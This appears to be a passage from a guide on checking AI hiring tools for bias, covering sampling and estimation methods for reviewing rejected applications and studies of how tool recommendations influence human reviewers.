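Most of Group B applied for the job that was harder to get. The employer might want to ask why, but it won't find the answer in the tool's scores.

To avoid this, the employer can make the comparison within each vacancy and then combine the results, as in a Mantel–Haenszel test. In the vacancy with 100 applicants and ten places, Group B made up 40% of applicants, so its expected share was four places. It got three, which is a shortfall of one. The employer adds up the shortfalls from all its vacancies and divides the total by the standard deviation expected by chance to get a z-score. One such vacancy is not evidence of bias, but ten identical ones give a z-score of 2.1, and thirty give 3.7.

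### Gaps without errors and errors without gaps

Even a large and significant gap does not prove that the tool made mistakes. If 11% of Group A and 8.5% of Group B meet the written criteria, a tool that makes no mistakes will produce exactly the campaign's figures. The difference may come from earlier inequality in education or work, or from the employer's own recruitment. The EEOC recognises in its guidelines that a special recruiting programme can make a group's applicants atypical. An employer that encourages many more people from Group B to apply may lower that group's selection rate without changing the tool.

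Equal selection rates don't prove that a tool is fair either. Raghavan and Kim point out that tests comparing selection rates don't measure whether an assessment is correct. A tool could assess Group A carefully and pick 10% of Group B at random. If it also advances 10% of Group A, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if 500 of Group B's 4,000 members meet the criteria, the tool will advance only about 50 of them and reject the other 450.

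Reviewers can test for this by comparing wrongful rejection rates. If they read 200 random rejected files from each group and find 6 wrongful rejections in Group A and 18 in Group B, the tool's rejections are wrong three times as often for Group B. The difference has a z-score of 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 files from each group and the same error rates, the z-score would be 1.8, which is not statistically significant. The employer should therefore read some files from both groups even when its bias dashboard shows no gap.

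### What reviewers do after an alarm

Before anyone opens a file, an analyst should check the count. Duplicate applications can distort it, and the EEOC excludes people who withdrew. The analyst then finds the stage at which the gap opens. Suppose the campaign's tool asks knockout questions before it scores anyone:

| Stage | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | 5,400 of 6,000 (90%) | 3,000 of 4,000 (75%) | 0.83 |
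| Score and cut-off | 660 of 5,400 (12.2%) | 340 of 3,000 (11.3%) | 0.93 |
| Whole process | 660 of 6,000 (11%) | 340 of 4,000 (8.5%) | 0.77 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it because the stages' impact ratios multiply. A provider that tested only its scoring model would report no problem. The gap at the scoring stage could be due to chance (z = 1.2), so reviewers should start with the knockout questions.

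If the gap opens at the scoring stage, the analyst can recalculate the ratio at several cut-offs to find the score band responsible. A cluster of Group B applicants just below the cut-off suggests that many of them are losing a point or two for the same reason, such as a career gap. A cluster near zero more likely means that the software could not read their files. Moving the cut-off may close the measured gap, but Raghavan and Kim warn that the ranking can still strongly favour one group, which matters if recruiters see the scores later.

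Next, reviewers compare matched files. Software pairs applicants from the two groups who applied for the same vacancy with the same required qualifications and similar experience, then selects the pairs in which only one advanced. If the rejected applicant belongs to Group B in 42 of 60 such pairs, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Reviewers read all 60 pairs, including the 18 in which the Group B applicant advanced, and check whether the written criteria explain the different outcomes. They should not know which group each applicant belongs to, because they may have biases of their own.

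The employer should match candidates only on what the job requires. If the tool wrongly penalises career gaps and the analyst pairs people with similar gaps, the tool will tend to reject both members of a pair and the analyst won't see the fault.

The reviewers look for a criterion that affects the outcome but has little to do with the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established this area of US law, an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. A trained model may use a criterion that no one chose. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* describes a CV tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men for technical roles, partly because it compared candidates with the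 company's mostly male technical staff. Reviewers cannot find such a criterion in the tool's settings, so they have to infer it from the pairs and can then test their suspicion with counterfactual re-scoring.

The employer must also decide whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. If it hasn't sent the rejections, it should hold those from the suspect stage, since reading 120 files at 12 minutes each takes only 24 hours of staff time. If the reviewers find a criterion unrelated to the job, the employer should switch off that part of the tool, score the applications again and reopen any rejections already sent. If a real requirement explains the gap, the employer should check whether another test would work as well with less effect on Group B before it resumes and records why. If no one can explain a large gap, letting the tool keep rejecting people at that stage would be hard to justify.

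An employer should not adjust the results just to make the ratio pass. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case as evidence that fear of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. Correcting a fault that reviewers have found in the files is safer than changing outcomes to improve a figure, and more useful to the applicants the fault affected.

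### Missing demographic data

Employers can make these calculations only if they know which applicants belong to which group. Most of the tools that the ICO examined in its work with employers had an optional demographic question at the end of the process, and employers used the answers to monitor for bias, not to make decisions. If a knockout question ends the application early, the people it removes never reach the demographic question, so the employer lacks the data it needs to check the knockout question for bias.

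Many applicants won't answer an optional question. Suppose 20% of each group in the campaign skip it, and 200 of these 2,000 people advance. Among those who answer, the rates are still 11% and 8.5%. But if all 200 belonged to Group A, the true ratio would be 0.56, and if all 200 belonged to Group B, that group would have the higher rate. Neither extreme is likely, but the employer should report non-respondents separately and be suspicious of the ratio if their selection rate differs much from that of respondents.

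If employers fill the gaps by guessing sex or ethnicity from names, random mistakes will make a real difference between groups look smaller. If software put 20% of each group in the wrong group, the campaign's ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.86, and z would fall from 4.1 to 2.4. The mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because people change their names on marriage and many names are shared by several ethnic groups.

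Guessing is also legally risky. The ICO expects data used to monitor discrimination to be accurate enough to be effective, and the monitoring to comply with data protection law. A deliberate guess about a named applicant's ethnicity is probably special category data, as a survey answer would be, even though the applicant may not know it exists. Improving the survey and explaining clearly who will see the answers is usually safer. The employer should keep those answers away from recruiters and the tool.

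In the US, the legal reasons to collect this data are weakening. The National Law Review reports that a separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) describes a plan to abolish the annual federal report on the make-up of each large employer's workforce, though several states have their own reporting requirements. An employer that stops collecting the data will give claimants fewer figures to use against it, but it will also be unable to tell whether its tool is excluding a group.

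Bias against small groups is still hard to detect even with complete data. The EEOC asks for calculations for any group that makes up more than 2% of applicants, a threshold of 200 people in the campaign. If everyone else advances at 10%, the rate for a group of 200 has to fall to about 6% before the gap is statistically significant.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. The EEOC does not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because it assumes that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on either sex or any ethnic group is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But with four subgroups of equal size, a tool could advance 13% of white men and Black women and only 7% of white women and Black men, and comparisons by sex or race alone would show 10% for every group. Testing every combination isn't a good answer, because two sexes, five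 ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 subgroups, with an average of 333 applicants each and many more chances of a false alarm. For a subgroup of 40 people, reviewers can skip the statistics and read every file in about eight hours.

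## Dividing reviews between random and triggered files

Reading every file from a subgroup of 40 takes eight of the 78 hours that the employer also needs for its random sample, and every other trigger draws on the same hours. With 400 reviews, the employer has to decide how to divide them between randomly drawn and flagged files. Reviewing flagged files uncovers more wrongful rejections per review and so puts more people back into the process, while reviewing random files shows how many wrongful rejections the triggers miss.

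Suppose the triggers flag 900 of the 9,000 rejected files in the invented campaign, and 135 of the flagged rejections (15%) are wrongful. The 8,100 unflagged rejections also include 135 wrongful ones, a rate of only 1.67%. The total is 270, as in earlier examples, and the triggers have a recall of 50%.

### Why the error rate in flagged files misleads

An employer that reviewed only flagged files would find errors in about 15% of them. If it applied that rate to all 9,000 rejections, it would expect 1,350 wrongful ones, five times the true number. Flagged files don't represent the rest because they were selected for being more likely to contain errors. Even after reviewing all 900 flagged files, the employer would know that 135 were wrongful but not how many of the other 8,100 were.

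This mistake is easier to make with a mixed sample. If reviewers read 250 flagged and 150 unflagged files and find 40 errors, a manager may divide 40 by 400 and report an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 3%. With 95 flagged and 305 unflagged files, the same calculation would give about 5% for the same tool. A monthly chart of this figure would rise and fall with the split, even if the tool never changed. The pass mark of seven errors in 400 files doesn't work for a mixed sample either, because it is meant for 400 random files.

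### Four ways to spend 400 reviews

The standard error in this table is the typical distance between the estimated number of wrongful rejections and the true number, 270. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true number, though this is only a rough guide when reviewers find very few wrongful rejections.

| How the employer chooses the files | Wrongful rejections found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
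|---|---|---|
| 400 at random from all 9,000 | 12 | 75 |
| 95 flagged, 305 unflagged | 19 | 66 |
| 250 flagged, 150 unflagged | 40 | 86 |
| 400 flagged | 60 | No estimate for the other 8,100 |

The split of 95 and 305 does better than the fully random sample on both measures. An employer whose triggers work this well has little reason to select all its files at random.

After that, the employer has to give up precision to find more errors. Moving another 155 reviews to flagged files finds about 21 more wrongly rejected applicants and raises the standard error by 30%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the employer will do with the estimate. If it already knows that the tool rejects hundreds of suitable applicants and is waiting for the provider to fix it, returning 21 people to the process is probably more useful than narrowing the range. Precision matters more if the employer is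 deciding whether to trust a new tool.

With the split of 250 and 150, there is also a risk that the sample of unflagged files will include no wrongful rejections, which the standard error doesn't show. The 150 unflagged files contain 2.5 wrongful rejections on average, but there is about an 8% chance that they contain none. The employer would then estimate that its triggers had caught every wrongful rejection, when they had missed 135 people. With 305 unflagged files, the chance of this is below 1%.

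### Estimating the total from a split sample

To estimate the total, the employer treats flagged and unflagged files as two strata. It multiplies the error rate found in each stratum by the number of files in that stratum, then adds the results:

estimated total = N₁ × (x₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ ÷ n₂)

Here N is the number of files in a stratum, n is the number reviewed and x is the number of wrongful rejections found. If reviewers find 14 wrongful rejections in 95 of 900 flagged files and five in 305 of 8,100 unflagged ones, the estimated total is 900 × 14/95 + 8,100 × 5/305, or about 265.

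This works because reviewers read a random sample of each stratum, so the error rate they find there is right on average. The employer must therefore pick the 95 flagged files at random from the 900. If it picks the most suspicious-looking ones, the estimate will be too high. An employer that wants to read the most suspicious files should put them in a third stratum and review all of them.

The formula for the standard error is in *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026), a paper on estimating averages when each check is expensive. For a total, it is:

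standard error = √[ Σ N² × (1 − n/N) × S² ÷ n ]

The sum runs over the strata. S² is the variance within a stratum, which for a yes-or-no verdict is very nearly p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. The term (1 − n/N) reduces the sampling error when reviewers have read a large part of a stratum. The flagged files, with 95 reviews, contribute about 972 to the sum, and the unflagged files, with 305, contribute about 3,393. The total is 4,365, and its square root is 66. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged files, although they contain only half of the errors.

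The same figures give an estimate of the triggers' recall. Five errors in 305 files give a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 3.8%, or 57 to 306 people among the 8,100. If the flagged files contain about 133 wrongful rejections, recall is somewhere between 30% and 70%. That range is wide, but an employer could not calculate it without random files.

### The split that gives the most precise estimate

If the employer samples each stratum in proportion to its size, it reviews 40 flagged and 360 unflagged files, and the standard error is 73. The employer can lower this error by working out in which stratum one more review would reduce it most.

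For each stratum, let w be the number of files multiplied by S, the standard deviation of the verdicts, and let n be the number of reviews. The only part of the squared standard error that depends on how the employer splits its reviews is w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂. One more review in a stratum reduces that stratum's term by w²/[n(n + 1)]. With the proportional split, reviewing one more flagged file would reduce the sum by 63, and reviewing one more unflagged file would reduce it by only 8. The employer should therefore move reviews to the flagged files until the two reductions are about equal, which happens when the reviews are in the same ratio as the values of w.

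Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the campaign, w is 900 × √(0.15 × 0.85), or 321, for flagged files and 8,100 × √(0.0167 × 0.9833), or 1,037, for unflagged ones. Flagged files should therefore get 95 of the 400 reviews, which is 400 × 321/(321 + 1,037). They are 10% of the files but get 24% of the reviews because their verdicts vary more.

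If some files take longer to review, the employer divides each w by the square root of the time per file. Suppose a flagged file takes twice as long as an unflagged one because the reviewer has to listen to a recording. If the employer has enough time for 400 unflagged reviews, the best split is about 61 flagged and 278 unflagged files.

The employer needs the error rates to calculate the split, but it has to review files to learn them. It can estimate the rates with a pilot, but a small pilot can be worse than none. If reviewers start with 20 unflagged files, there is a 71% chance that they find no errors. The estimated variance is then zero, and the formula allocates no more reviews to the 8,100 unflagged files, which contain half the errors. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that treated early variance estimates as exact could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was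 small. Their own method allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, so it keeps sampling from strata with few checks. On a set of real online comments, it came within about 8% of the best possible result.

Sampling by score band, a simpler method, may be good enough. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of estimating how people would rate AI systems' answers when they can rate only some of them. The researchers divided the answers into ten bands by automatic score, sampled each band in proportion to its size and combined the human ratings as in the formula above. Also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by only another 1% to 5%.

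Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it increased the error in some cases, when the automatic scores were confident but people's verdicts varied. Recruitment tools can have the same problem, as in the earlier example of the misread foreign degree. Liu and colleagues studied preferences between two answers and verdicts on whether an answer's cited evidence supported it, so the gains may differ for wrongful rejections. In the campaign, Neyman allocation reduces the mean squared error by 18% compared with proportional allocation if the employer guesses the error rates correctly. If the employer expected only 0.2% of unflagged rejections to be wrongful, it would choose 188 flagged and 212 unflagged files, and the standard error would return to 73.

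A proportional split is a sensible start for an employer with no earlier results, which can then use the error rates from one campaign to set the split for the next. Changing the split halfway through in response to early results, then pooling all the files, can bias the estimated error rate for unflagged files downward. If the first unflagged files happen to contain no errors, the employer moves its reviews elsewhere and the low estimate goes uncorrected. If they happen to contain many, the employer reviews more unflagged files and the estimate falls.

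### Files flagged by more than one trigger

Two strata are enough when a file is either flagged or not. With a dozen triggers, a file may have any combination of flags, and many combinations will apply to only a handful of files. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a method that avoids the need for a separate stratum for each combination by weighting each reviewed file by the inverse of its chance of review.

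Suppose a career-gap trigger flags 600 files and a foreign-qualification trigger flags 400, with 100 files flagged by both. Software gives every rejected file a 3.5% chance of review. Files flagged for a career gap also get a separate 5% chance, and files flagged for a foreign qualification get a separate 15% chance. A file with both flags goes unreviewed only if none of the three draws selects it, which has a probability of 0.965 × 0.95 × 0.85, or 78%, so its chance of review is 22%. The scheme produces about 400 reviews in total.

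Each wrongful rejection that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by its chance of review:

| Flag | Files | Chance of review | Weight | Wrongful rejections found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap only | 500 | 8.3% | 12.0 | 3 | 36 |
| Qualification only | 300 | 18.0% | 5.6 | 11 | 61 |
| Both | 100 | 22.1% | 4.5 | 8 | 36 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 3.5% | 28.6 | 5 | 143 |
| All files | 9,000 | | | 27 | 276 |

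The estimate is right on average because each wrongful rejection adds an average of 1 to the total, whatever its flags, as long as its chance of review is above zero. For example, a wrongful rejection with a 3.5% chance of review adds about 28.6 if reviewers read it and nothing if they don't, so its average contribution is 0.035 × 28.6, or about 1.

Weighting cannot correct for files that have no chance of being drawn. Suppose the employer excludes files scoring below 2 out of 10 from every draw because they look hopeless. Its estimate then misses any applicant who scored 1 because the software failed to read a degree, and the results will not show the omission. Every rejected file therefore needs some chance of review, including those that no trigger flags.

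A tiny chance of selection is not much better, because a file with a 0.1% chance has a weight of 1,000, and a single error in it would add 1,000 people to the estimate. The employer should set a minimum chance high enough to keep the weights reasonable. Even at 3.5%, one mistaken verdict on an unflagged file moves the estimate by 29 people, so a second reviewer should check every error found in these files.

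The software has to store each file's chance of review when it makes the draw, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. If the employer reviews every file with a complaint, each of those files has a 100% chance of review and a weight of 1. If a manager opens a file on a hunch, its chance of review is unknown. The employer should correct any mistake the manager finds but leave the file out of the estimate, unless the software also drew it.

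### What tax audits show about the random share

Tax authorities have the same problem as employers, with far more data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate audit programmes at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. One audited a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people failed to report. The other audited returns that looked likely to be wrong, to collect the unpaid tax. The IRS chose these returns partly with a statistical model trained only on the random audits.

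The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one programme could do both jobs. They took the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew, and treated each year's audits as the whole population. A computer could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year, a share close to the campaign's 400 in 9,000. It received the results a year later, used them to improve its next selections, and estimated the average amount of unreported tax. The researchers repeated this on 20 subsets of the data.

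| How the computer chose and estimated | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53% |
| All targeted, with a model's estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 37% |
| 10% random, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38% |
| 10% random, with an estimate from those files alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 points | 38% |
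| Mostly targeted, the rest by weighted chance | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38% |

Targeted audits found more than three times as much tax as random ones, but the estimate they produced was off by 16% on average. That estimate used a model to predict the result for every return, a much more careful method than applying the error rate in flagged files to all files. Making 10% of the audits random cut the error to 6%. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

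With only 60 random audits a year, the estimate from those audits alone was unbiased in theory but very imprecise. Raising their share to 40% narrowed the spread from 37 to 21 points but reduced the tax found to $33.1 million. The method in the last row of the table took 80% of its audits from the returns with the highest predicted errors. It drew the rest at random, with higher odds for riskier returns and a minimum chance for every group, and weighted the results as in the career-gap example. This gave a more precise estimate than the 10% random sample and raised almost the same revenue.

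The study is good evidence that a modest random share costs little and prevents a serious bias. The exact percentages don't apply to recruitment, because tax errors are amounts of money and a few returns account for much of the total, whereas a rejection is either wrongful or not. The test was also a replay of old audits, and the researchers assumed the auditors' findings were correct. In one respect, the case for random checks is stronger in recruitment. Henderson and colleagues note that critics object to random tax audits because they burden honest taxpayers, but an applicant loses nothing when a reviewer rereads a file.

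The employer should set a minimum number of random files for the campaign rather than a 10% share. Ten percent of 400 reviews is 40 files, and 40 unflagged files have an even chance of containing no errors. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 unflagged files would show that the error rate among the unflagged rejections is probably below 1%, or fewer than 81 people. A minimum of 300 would take up 75% of 400 reviews but only 7.5% of 4,000.

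With 400 reviews, a minimum of 300 random files leaves 100 for flagged files, which is close to the Neyman split. An employer that can't review 300 random files in one month can review 75 a month for four months, as long as the tool doesn't change. An employer that already knows its tool is faulty could reasonably reduce the random sample to 150 while it looks for more of the people affected. Even if reviewers found no wrongful rejections in those 150 files, there could still be about 160 among all the unflagged files.

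Setting a minimum for random reviews also makes the check harder to game. Henderson and colleagues point out that people who know they will never face an audit may stop complying. Similarly, a provider that knows its customer's triggers could concentrate on fixing the faults those triggers detect, but it cannot do this with randomly chosen files.

### Using random files to retune the triggers

After each campaign, the employer can use the weighted results to decide which triggers to keep. In the two-trigger example, the estimated error rate is about 7% for files flagged only for a career gap, about 20% for the qualification trigger, and 1.8% for unflagged files. The career-gap trigger is still useful, but more of the reviews should go to files flagged by the qualification trigger. If a trigger's error rate falls to that of the unflagged files, the provider may have fixed the fault, and the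 employer can retire the trigger. The employer should review a reasonable number of files first, because a sample of about 40 files with three errors could easily have had one or six by chance.

Employers can adjust thresholds in the same way. If the trigger flags employment gaps of 12 months or more, and the AI's scores are wrong just as often for unflagged files with gaps of nine to 12 months as for flagged files, the employer should lower the threshold.

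The errors in unflagged files are the most useful for finding new triggers, so reviewers should record the cause of each. If three of the five involve CVs laid out in two columns, they represent about 86 applicants. That estimate is very rough, but it is a good reason to write a trigger for two-column CVs and look for the other affected applicants. The employer has to test the new trigger on a fresh random sample, because a rule written to catch those three files will catch them even if it works poorly on others.

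If an employer retunes its triggers using only files that earlier triggers flagged, the triggers don't get better at finding other kinds of error. Suppose a model learns from reviewers' verdicts which files to flag next, and every verdict comes from a file with a career gap or a foreign qualification. The model gets better at sorting those files but learns nothing about two-column CVs. Its precision may rise every month while its recall falls, and the employer won't see the fall because reviewers check only flagged files.

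A new fault can then go unnoticed for a long time. If an update makes the tool misread apprenticeships and wrongly reject 200 unflagged applicants, the error rate among flagged files will stay at 15%. A random sample of 305 unflagged files would contain seven or eight of the 200, more than doubling the errors reviewers usually find there.

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence from recruitment, although they studied models that choose whom to interview rather than checks on a tool. They had 88,666 applications to one large US company, which rejected 95% at the CV stage. They trained two models on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had both choose from nearly 40,000 later applicants. The first model always picked those with the best predicted chance of being hired. The second, the exploring model, added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data. After every 100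 applicants, the researchers updated both models with the results of their choices.

The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the people the first model chose, 27% of those the exploring model chose and 10% of those the recruiters chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4% of the first model's choices, 24% of the exploring model's and 9% of the recruiters'. Exploration therefore seems to have lowered the hiring rate by a few percentage points while providing information about people whom the first model almost never selected.

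Li and colleagues tested how quickly each model would respond to a change by simulating a rise in Black applicants' chance of being hired during 2018, until it reached 100%. The exploring model soon began to select many more of them. The first model eventually adjusted too, but much more slowly, because it selected so few for interview. In simulations with other groups, the delay was longest for those that the first model was least likely to select. A trigger that never sends reviewers a certain kind of file similarly makes it harder to detect changes in such files.

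The simulated change was extreme, and neither model showed clear learning in the real data, which covered only 16 months. The models could also learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. The study therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how quickly an employer's triggers would go out of date.

This kind of exploration also can't replace a random sample. The exploring model chose applicants because they were unusual, so their results don't represent everyone else's. When Henderson and colleagues tried a similar method on tax returns, its estimates were off by about 15%, almost as much as with purely targeted audits. An employer can use some of its triggered reviews for unusual files, but it still needs its minimum number of random reviews.

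The tax study offers evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Purely targeted selection found the most tax over the whole period, so its blind spots cannot have been severe. The researchers suggest that the returns changed enough from year to year, and the model made enough mistakes, to keep bringing in unfamiliar cases. They warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. The model had also started with two years of random audits.

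Results from targeted files are also worth keeping. When Henderson and colleagues trained their model on random audits alone, it found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less tax than when they included targeted audits. They caution, however, that including targeted audits can worsen biases. An employer can likewise train its triggers on all reviewed files, weighted by their chance of review, and keep some random files out of the training to measure what the new triggers miss.

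## How seeing the tool's output changes a reviewer's judgement

An employer that estimates its tool's error rate from reviewers' verdicts needs reviewers to judge independently of the tool. If a reviewer is more likely to reject an applicant after seeing that the tool did, the review will undercount the tool's errors. In the invented campaign, a random sample of 400 rejected files contains 12 wrongful rejections on average. Reviewers who deferred to the tool in half of these cases would report about six, so a batch that should fail the limit of seven errors would probably pass.

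### Choices made with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow a racially biased tool. They recruited 575 people in the US through Prolific, a website for research participants, and had usable data from 528 after exclusions. Participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's CV suited a different job. Names and memberships of student and heritage groups indicated race. The researchers used work histories that a separate group had given the most similar ratings, so that neither race had the better candidates.

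A participant who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two people of one race and one of the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority. Participants first chose without any recommendations, then saw a simulated tool's recommendations in three more scenarios. One set was even-handed, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias copied the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. The severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For the well-paid jobs, the results were:

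| Tool's recommendations | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups almost equally unless the tool was biased, in which case their choices closely followed its bias in either direction. Their choices differed significantly from the tool's only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed it about 90% of the time. The pattern was similar for the badly paid jobs.

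The tool influenced even participants who had a low opinion of it. When it was severely biased against white candidates for well-paid jobs, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without it. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it gives an employer reason to doubt a reviewer who says they ignored the score.

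Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when pairing a race with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The effect of task order depended significantly on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% is only a trend. It also reflects stereotyping in general, whatever the tool recommended, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The test takes five minutes and may be worth trying, but an employer shouldn't count on it to stop a biased tool from influencing reviewers.

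The participants were members of the public, and no real applicant's job was at stake. A more important limit for quality review is that the four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the tool was not a mistake by the job criteria. A recommendation may have much less effect when one applicant clearly meets the requirements and another doesn't. The tool also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment could not show whether people would follow an obviously wrong recommendation. Participants still chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 scenarios, which suggests a good deal of careless reading. The researchers excluded those scenarios, along with others affected by a mistake in the recommendations, and analysed the remaining 1,526.

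### Recruiters who improved on a tool's list

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that professional recruiters made a tool's results more equal. The study covers 27 months and 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about a vacancy. From 2023, the tool showed them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search. They could use or skip the list, then search the database themselves.

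For each month, the researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. This is an impact ratio with men always as the comparison group, so equal contact rates would give 1.

| How candidates were chosen | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the tool's list, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
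| – those they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence that the tool helped, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The paper also reports the gap as 0.063, although these averages differ by only 0.041. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have produced a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters actually contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. Their choices therefore removed a little over a quarter of the gap between the tool's list and equal treatment.

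The ratio compares everyone with an available CV, qualified or not, so it can't show whether the tool or the recruiters overlooked anyone who met the criteria. Many genders were guesses from first names, though the trends held among people who had stated their gender.

These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who compared people's choices with and without a tool, whereas Kaya and Bogers mainly compared a tool's choices with and without human involvement. A recruiter can correct part of a tool's bias and still be influenced by the rest. At Jobindex, the ratio for candidates contacted from the list was slightly lower than for recruiters who worked without it, which is consistent with some influence, though the vacancies differed.

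The recruiters also worked in conditions that made it easier to judge independently. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and genders, and recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could search well beyond the list. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw each candidate's race, had four minutes and could choose from only five CVs. A reviewer who opens one rejected file with the tool's score beside it is probably more like these participants than like the recruiters.

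### Professionals with better and worse tools

Earlier experiments with professionals suggest that a tool can influence people who often disagree with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The 706 HR professionals chose between pairs of job applicants, and the bankers chose between loan applicants. Some had no tool, while others had either a "fair" tool that left out gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had.

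The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when a tool's overall grades differed by two points, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Still, the discriminatory tool changed their overall preference for women into a preference for men. The fair tool removed the gender preference but not the preference based on nationality.

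An employer therefore can't treat many overrides as proof that its reviewers are independent. Participants were paid according to how well the applicants they chose had performed, and most would have earned more by following either tool every time, so these overrides were not mostly skilled corrections. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

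A more accurate tool can make the people checking it less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. They had to identify applicants with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua checked their answers against scores from an international skills survey. He randomly gave some recruiters a tool that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75%, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters with the better tool judged the applicants less accurately. On average, those with the worse tool spent longer on the CVs and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference, so employers shouldn't assume that experience keeps reviewers careful.

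Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a person checks a case only if the expected benefit is worth the effort. Suppose a reviewer in the campaign reads a file carefully only when the chance that the tool is wrong seems higher than 4%. If 10% of the tool's rejections are wrongful, the reviewer reads every file carefully and catches all the errors. If an improved tool lowers the rate to 3%, the reviewer stops reading carefully and 270 people remain wrongly rejected, so the final decisions are worse even though the tool is better. The model assumes that careful reading always gives the right answer, and real reviewers have other reasons to be thorough, but it shows why telling them that "the tool is 97% accurate" may be a bad idea. The employer can instead tell them what kinds of mistake the tool makes.

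*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using its employment records and job applications. Diversity fell after the company introduced algorithms, although it had intended the opposite. The researchers attribute this mainly to how recruiting managers and the algorithms interacted, rather than to bias in the algorithms, so an audit of the tool alone could have missed the main cause.

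These three studies predate the newest language-model tools. A tool that gives a fluent explanation for each score might be easier to challenge, because the reviewer can check its claims, or it might just be more persuasive.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if finding it is their only task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking bags at an airport. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

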